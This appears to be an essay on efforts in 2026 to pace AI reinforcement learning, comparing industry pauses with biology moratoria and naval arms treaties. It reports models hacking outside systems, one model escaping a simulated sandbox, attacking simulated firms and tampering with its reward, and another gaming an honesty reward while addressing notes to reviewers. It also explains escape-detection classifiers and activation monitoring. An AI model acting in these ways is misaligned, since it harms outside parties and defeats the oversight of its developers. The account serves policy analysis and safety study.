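Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the names of 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen from OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A count on the day of publication found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their respective staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz found the absence of Elon Musk's xAI conspicuous.

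OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of the differences between the signatories' views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not become excessive.

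Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement for understating the danger. He doubted that "security measures" or stronger oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would do much to control a superintelligent machine. Mowshowitz agreed with part of this but defended the vague wording because it let people with different views of the risk support the same preparations. People who would never accept a specific numerical limit on RL could also sign, so the long list of names is weak evidence of how many would support a cap.

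### OpenAI stops some training

OpenAI told Axios in early August that it was holding back some work, and announced its pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

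Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating text in any research-cluster run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

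OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly so that researchers could study how the models behaved before the large run. It did not announce a pause in pretraining. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reasonably described the pause as narrower than the word implies.

During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. It began requiring stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, added network barriers so that one break-in would not by itself open a route to the internet, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Work on Astra had to meet the strictest standard, and a significant number of Astra jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

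In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously it concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and left some tool-using runs uncovered.

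OpenAI also applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL, improved its reward models to better detect unsafe behaviour, and trained models to be more honest about what they had done.

OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run is the closest any developer has come to capping its own RL compute, since it blocked that run while allowing smaller ones. But OpenAI did not disclose the run's size or how much evidence of alignment it would require before starting it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had applied a demanding standard or briefly postponed the run.

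The two-week halt would have had a much smaller effect than a lasting cap. Suppose a company plans a 13-week RL run and loses two weeks of it for good. By Ord's figure of 15 points for each tenfold change in RL compute, its score on a mathematics test would fall by

$$15\times\log_{10}\frac{13}{11}\approx 1.1\ \text{points}$$

The same figure gave a loss of about 8.5 points under Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 per cent cap. If the company instead finished its run two weeks late, it would lose no capability.

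### Anthropic stops its riskier environments

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Claude models had broken into real systems during tests run by outside organisations, so the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models" for several weeks. Nolan describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than what Anthropic announced.

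Before restarting RL, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape an RL environment, and designed it to avoid rewarding models for evading detection. By the end of August, most RL had resumed. Some risky environments were still on hold pending human review, and others pending a better version of the classifier.

OpenAI had stopped RL on particular models, whereas Anthropic stopped it in particular environments. Anthropic's approach targets the tasks most likely to cause trouble, but it does not necessarily reduce the total amount of RL, because a company can use the same chips to train in environments it considers safe. Anthropic did not say what share of its RL it had stopped.

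In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of RL, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before continuing.

By spring, it was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for broken tasks, reward hacking or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards. These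 measures took substantial resources, but RL continued during the freeze, which applied only to changes in the environments.

An experiment described in the August announcement supports this focus on repairs. Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model invented the result of every tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward function. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

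The public models were also trained with RL, so the comparison suggests that environment quality matters a great deal. However, Anthropic did not vary quality and quantity separately, and it found that its repairs were imperfect. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

### Who could check the pauses

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary changes "a good first step" but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of improvised decisions. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that helped to organise the July statement, so he already favoured a joint system. His criticism still fits the facts, because neither company made its pause depend on what rivals did or named an outsider who had checked that the training had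 stopped.

OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in outsiders to study the incidents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its agents had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Investigators with such access might learn a lot about a training pause, but confirming which RL runs a company has switched off is a different task from examining what models did during an attack.

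Some people in the industry credited the July statement for the pauses. A researcher known online as Roon, who had signed it, welcomed them but hoped that next time companies would act before an accident. The incidents explain the pauses at least as well, since both companies had urgent security problems to fix. Their decisions show that a leading developer can interrupt RL without a treaty, but they are weak evidence that one would do so before something went wrong, or for much longer than a few weeks.

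Anthropic described its summer measures as pacing within a company, not across the industry. It called for a lawful and verifiable system for industry-wide pacing.

### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". The standards are voluntary, and the accord carries no penalties (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

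The accord included xAI, which Mowshowitz had noticed was absent from the July statement, and all six signatories supported outside evaluation. But the companies did not agree to reduce any kind of training, and the accord did not limit how much RL they could do.

The document refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stronger measures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a serious problem for an arrangement that relies mainly on companies policing themselves.

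### A wait and a pretraining delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced two further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Lotz reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models' capabilities (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Like the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, this wait doesn't restrict the amount of RL.

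Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of precaution than the summer pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

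But this was a delay in pretraining, and it could even have led to more RL. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time and compute on post-training them. SemiAnalysis projects that at the end of 2026 pretraining will take 7 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute and post-training 55 per cent. A company with that division could move all its pretraining compute to post-training and increase the latter by

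$$\frac{7}{55}\approx 13\ \text{per cent}$$

There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Another commenter thought that a developer that made such a public promise and then secretly raced ahead would probably be exposed by a whistleblower. Compute disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would be a more reliable check.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. They could in principle check both the wait and the delay if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and compute logs.

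In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical of the strategy behind these steps. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread as rivals compete for staff and customers. This works best if Anthropic is a leader. Mowshowitz objects that staying in the lead also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

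| Step | Restriction on RL | Joint action | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought paper, July 2025 | Discourages rewards that make reasoning harder to read; no limit on amount | Researchers from several rivals | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | Employees of several rivals; two companies endorsed it | No commitment to check |
| OpenAI's pause, disclosed 18 August 2026 | Two weeks for models meant for release; longer hold on the largest planned run | No | None announced for the pause |
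| Anthropic's pause, disclosed 31 August 2026 | Several weeks in higher-risk environments | No | None announced for the pause |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Six companies | Outside evaluators, but no penalties |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | None | No | Possible through embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | None on the amount | No | Possible through embedded evaluators |

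### Governments

The US government has intervened more forcefully in the release of models than in their training. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Such restrictions can cost a company a lot of revenue and might make it less eager to train the next model, but they do not stop it from continuing RL on a model that customers cannot use.

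In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The request was not legally binding, and developers that followed it would still be subject to federal antitrust law.

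Diplomatic efforts have not addressed limits on training either. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other about an escaped agent, but not to verify how much RL the other was doing.

Britain's proposal is broader. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal does not include a training limit, though independent checks could eventually help to verify one.

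Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to agree on a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he says, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. Amodei opposes a pause, and neither government has offered to stop first.

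## Research moratoria agreed by scientists

Biologists have several times limited their use of a method before any law required it. Their 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked well, but later attempts with influenza viruses and human embryos had more mixed results. A newer campaign aims to prevent the creation of a kind of organism that nobody can yet build.

### The recombinant DNA letter

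Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. But by the summer of 1973 other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

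In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories asked researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

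The signatories also explained how the pause could end. They asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best placed to do the experiments they were giving up.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this. The pause lasted only about seven months.

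### Asilomar and the weakened bacteria

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. They called the containment levels they assigned provisional and expected to raise or lower them.

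| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from most cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or most animal viruses | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
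| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for existing containment | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins; growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make harmful products | Researchers should not do the experiment yet |

A researcher who wanted to copy mouse DNA in bacteria needed stricter containment than one who wanted to copy frog DNA, because the participants thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

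The scientists most trusted biological barriers, which were bacteria and carrier DNA that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama took more than a year to build one weakened strain, which could not make its cell wall without a nutrient that the laboratory had to supply.

NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. If someone spilled a litre of culture containing $10^{12}$ bacteria, the number of survivors would be about

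$$10^{12}\times 10^{-8}=10^{4}$$

Ten thousand survivors could still cause harm if the bacteria were dangerous, so researchers also needed physical barriers, and the participants worried about large volumes. At the highest level of biological containment, researchers had to test the weakened bacteria by feeding them to animals.

### Enforcement and relaxation

NIH funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 after a temporary halt to some experiments at Harvard and MIT, so the National Library of Medicine is not quite right to report that none of the federal, state or local controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law. In Europe, scientific advisers left each country to choose between the American guidelines and a British system, according to *Asilomar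 Across the Atlantic*.

NIH did not directly control private companies, and commercial pressure came quickly. By 1977 several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the resulting material. A Harvard group went to a high-containment laboratory in England to work with the human gene. Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest rules, and announced in 1978 that they had made human insulin. A developer might similarly avoid a limit on reinforcement learning by getting a similar result with a method that the limit's definition doesn't cover.

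Researchers also had to find out whether the feared experiments were dangerous without simply doing them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could learn this without taking at least a minimal risk. Scientists at NIH eventually tested the danger directly, under the strictest containment. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. In the first version of the experiment, published in 1979, none of the mice became infected.

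Starting in 1979, NIH lowered many containment requirements, and it soon exempted most routine experiments. The guidelines were still in place in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but reduce the paperwork for low-risk work.

Asilomar has had critics from the start. At an earlier conference there in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The researchers who wanted to use the method had largely decided which risks mattered, and later historians, including Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, criticised the organisers for concentrating on laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and human genetic engineering. According to *A Controversy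 On Tape*, it was also an open question at the time whether people should move genes between species at all.

The later evidence that most of the work was safe also limits the comparison with RL. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause briefly and then relax their rules as they learn more, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have stopped using a valuable method for years if the danger had proved real.

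### Influenza gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to withhold details from publication because someone might use the method to start a pandemic.

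In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals and on experiments with the viruses they had already made. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and for governments to review the rules. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013. By then, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had both published their results in full, and the researchers had decided that work could resume wherever governments had settled the conditions for it. Scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for new rules.

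The US government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 existing NIH projects, but NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such projects individually. During the pause, laboratories abroad without US funding were free to continue.

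US policy has since become much stricter. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that NIH suspended 40 projects under a May 2025 executive order, and that they were still suspended in September 2026. About half of them were on tuberculosis. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for work that could cause serious harm by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. An independent body reviews borderline projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

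The review body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules each year. If a laboratory made three false declarations, the chance that at least one would be audited could therefore reach

$$1-0.75^{3}\approx 0.58$$

The policy does not ban privately funded work, and a ban would require new legislation. But universities that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded gain-of-function research every year.

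Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safe facilities than risk banning useful work on disease. After more than a decade of reviews, scientists still disagree about which experiments a rule should cover. Developers could have the same trouble with RL, because the same method can teach a model to cheat or to be more truthful.

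### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it fairly easy to change DNA in human embryos, and a child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, strongly discouraged anyone from trying this in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They supported laboratory research on embryos as long as researchers did not use the embryos to start a pregnancy.

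This limit suited embryo editing better than it would have suited recombinant DNA research, where a single escaped bacterium could multiply. An edited embryo in a dish cannot spread, so researchers could study the method without exposing the public to it. But the statement had no penalties, and a small team with access to a fertility clinic could ignore it.

The norm held for less than three years. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had advised against it, but none alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

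In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on clinical use of heritable genome editing, perhaps for five years. Countries would commit voluntarily and could later decide individually whether to allow particular uses. Other leading scientists preferred detailed safety standards to a formal moratorium, and no binding global agreement followed. In 2023, the organisers of a third summit said heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time.

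Private money has since entered the field. In 2025 a company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. A public funder's refusal to pay has little effect on a company like this. The same year, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Mirror life

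Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life uses only one form of most of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so immune systems, viruses and other natural enemies might fail to recognise or attack it. It could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

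Public funders once supported work on mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to design and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Funders in China and the European Union backed related projects. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked towards making mirror cells, later warned against them, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports.

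In December 2024 Adamala and 37 colleagues recommended in *Science* that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would not be extremely dangerous. They also asked funders not to support such work. In 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after another meeting at Asilomar. Two of the original 38 wrote in *Think Global Health* that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

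They do not think weakened bacteria would solve the problem this time. A designer could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could later remove that safeguard. The recommendation therefore covers even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards. It allows researchers to make individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

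The difficult cases fall between mirror molecules and mirror cells. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins. A mirror ribosome could help make drugs but would also be a major step towards mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, would prefer that nobody make one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that he might accept it if researchers promised never to put it in a cell.

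Zhu (2025), who leads a laboratory in China trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, argues that restrictions on this kind of basic research would be premature. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell is far more complicated. Zhu would wait to regulate mirror organisms until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and he thinks there would still be time to do so then.

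Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue against waiting because they see few reliable warning signs and fear that the first successful experiment could also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Zhu's checkpoint would be easy to see if researchers published their work, but a secret project might pass it unnoticed. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on rules that take effect when someone reaches the checkpoint.

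The evidence on the danger is incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but it is less certain that the organism could evade the immune system. Fady wants laboratories to test this with mirror molecules, which would not require making a living organism.

No group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism in July 2026, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). A US policy from that month bars federal funding for creating one. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but no treaty or general legal ban exists. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the technology was still 10 to 30 years away. Researchers have therefore given up fairly little so far, since nobody has yet had to hold back from making a mirror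 organism they could have made.

### How far AI developers resemble the biologists

There are only a few frontier AI developers, which should make agreement easier than in genome editing. They also need large data centres, while an embryo-editing team can work in a small laboratory. But the biologists who signed a pause could usually decide what their own laboratories did next, whereas the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement mostly could not decide this for their companies. Their chief executives also answer to investors.

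NIH could enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines by withholding grants. No public funder has similar power over frontier AI developers, which pay for RL with money from customers and investors. Chip makers or cloud companies could in principle refuse to supply a developer that broke a limit, but they would lose sales.

The profits from RL are also much larger and more immediate. Suppose survival is worth 1 to a group, a dangerous project would add a prize worth $V$, and the project has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe. If nobody else is pursuing it, the group gains by going ahead only if

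$$(1-p)(1+V)>1 \quad\text{or}\quad V>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the prize must be worth more than a quarter as much as survival to justify the risk. A mirror bacterium seems unlikely to be worth that much to a drug company, especially if the company can make mirror molecules without one. In Gan's example of an AI race, control of the technology is worth four times as much as survival, and competition makes restraint even harder.

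Publication helped the biologists police one another. Scientists get credit for discoveries by revealing them, so a secret experiment brings little reward. The influenza work became controversial when the teams tried to publish it, and He Jiankui announced his own results. An AI company can sell a model improved by a secret RL run without disclosing the training method, so secrecy makes cheating more profitable and harder to detect.

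Developers could still borrow Asilomar's method of matching precautions to risk. A small RL run on mathematics problems might need only ordinary computer security, while a large run on hacking tasks would need strict isolation and constant monitoring. The most dangerous runs would wait until better safeguards existed. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they paused some RL in the summer of 2026. But companies train their models to release them, whereas the weakened bacteria never had to leave the laboratory. Strong isolation can stop a model from attacking outside systems during training, but it doesn't prevent a habit of cheating that persists after training.

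## Treaties that capped, banned or replaced a technology

The biologists' moratoria depended mainly on professional norms and research funding. Governments have also limited technologies by treaty, and four examples show different problems an RL limit would face. The Washington Naval Treaty capped one measurable quantity, and navies shifted their effort to other ships. Negotiators of the nuclear test bans restricted the tests they could detect. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Montreal Protocol moved a whole industry to substitutes.

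### A cap on battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building battleships and scrap ships he listed by name. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of its aircraft carriers.

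| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked.

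The negotiators also had to define a ton. They counted the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Ships that were already complete kept the tonnage ratings their own navies had given them. In 1927 the British revealed that their older measure had left out some weight and that their capital ships totaled about 604,000 tons. The true ratio was therefore closer to 6:5:3 than 5:5:3, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act could create the same problem, because it would let each developer choose how to count its computing operations.

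Japan accepted the smaller share because it expected to do worse in a race. Its naval leaders wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but advised their delegate to settle for less because "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically" (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their Pacific island bases. A Chinese developer might likewise accept an unequal limit on RL compute if it expected to fall further behind without one, especially if it got something else in exchange.

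### The cruiser race

Countries soon began competing to build cruisers, smaller warships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen of the largest permitted type under construction, and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had started only two of the eight that Congress had authorised, but by February 1929 it had built, begun or authorised 33 cruisers, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. Braisted puts the total for all 33 at just over 300,000 tons, about 57 per cent of the country's allowance for capital ships.

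Navies also came to treat the limit on individual cruisers as a target, since they had little reason to build a 7,000-ton cruiser if a rival might meet it with one of 10,000 tons. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who judged that the conference ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of this class of ship. A ceiling on each RL run could similarly lead to larger runs if developers came to treat it as the normal size.

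At Geneva in 1927, the three main naval powers tried and failed to limit cruisers as well. Britain wanted at least 70, many of them small, to patrol its shipping routes. The Americans wanted fewer but larger ships that could cross the Pacific without many bases. American officials then proposed a "yardstick" to convert different cruisers into a common unit. Admiral Hilary Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He valued a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life at 60 per cent of its original value, while the navy's General Board put the figure at 50 per cent.

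That small disagreement had large effects. Applying Jones's gun factor to the whole of a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns gives it a value of 6,720 tons when new. At the end of its life it would count as 4,032 tons by Jones's figure for age and 3,360 by the Board's. For a fleet of 50 such ships, the difference would be

$$50\times(4{,}032-3{,}360)=33{,}600\ \text{tons}$$

which is more than three new heavy cruisers. Developers would face a similar argument if an RL limit gave different weights to generating rollouts and updating a model, or to rewards for results and rewards for individual steps. Each company would prefer the weights that favoured its own methods.

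The countries did agree on cruisers in London in 1930. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the compromise gave Japan 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at a ratio of 70 per cent, and 1.67 times at 60 per cent.

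The agreement caused a bitter fight in Tokyo. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi secured its approval but was shot soon afterward and died months later. Opponents of the treaties gradually drove supporters from influential positions in the navy. By the mid-1930s Japan was demanding equality with Britain and the United States. It gave formal notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* called for an end to "the ratio system". Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

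Dingman also blames a change in economic thinking. In the 1920s leaders believed that cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had found that building warships could revive an economy. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that arms treaties mostly confirm cuts governments have already decided to make. Britain was already cutting its naval budget in 1919, and Japan's navy minister privately wanted an excuse to abandon an expensive building plan. This explains why agreement came quickly, but each country would still have found it harder to scrap ships while its rivals kept theirs.

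The treaty achieved its main aim for about 14 years. Historians generally agree that it reduced spending and improved relations, although it didn't stop navies from competing. American admirals responded to the limits by improving their carriers, submarines and long-range operations, which later helped them defeat Japan. Developers under an RL cap would probably put similar effort into larger pretrained models, distillation and search. That shift would make people safer only if the replacements were less dangerous.

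### What test monitors could detect

In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The same posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to the National Security Archive. The scientists disagreed about how easily monitors could tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

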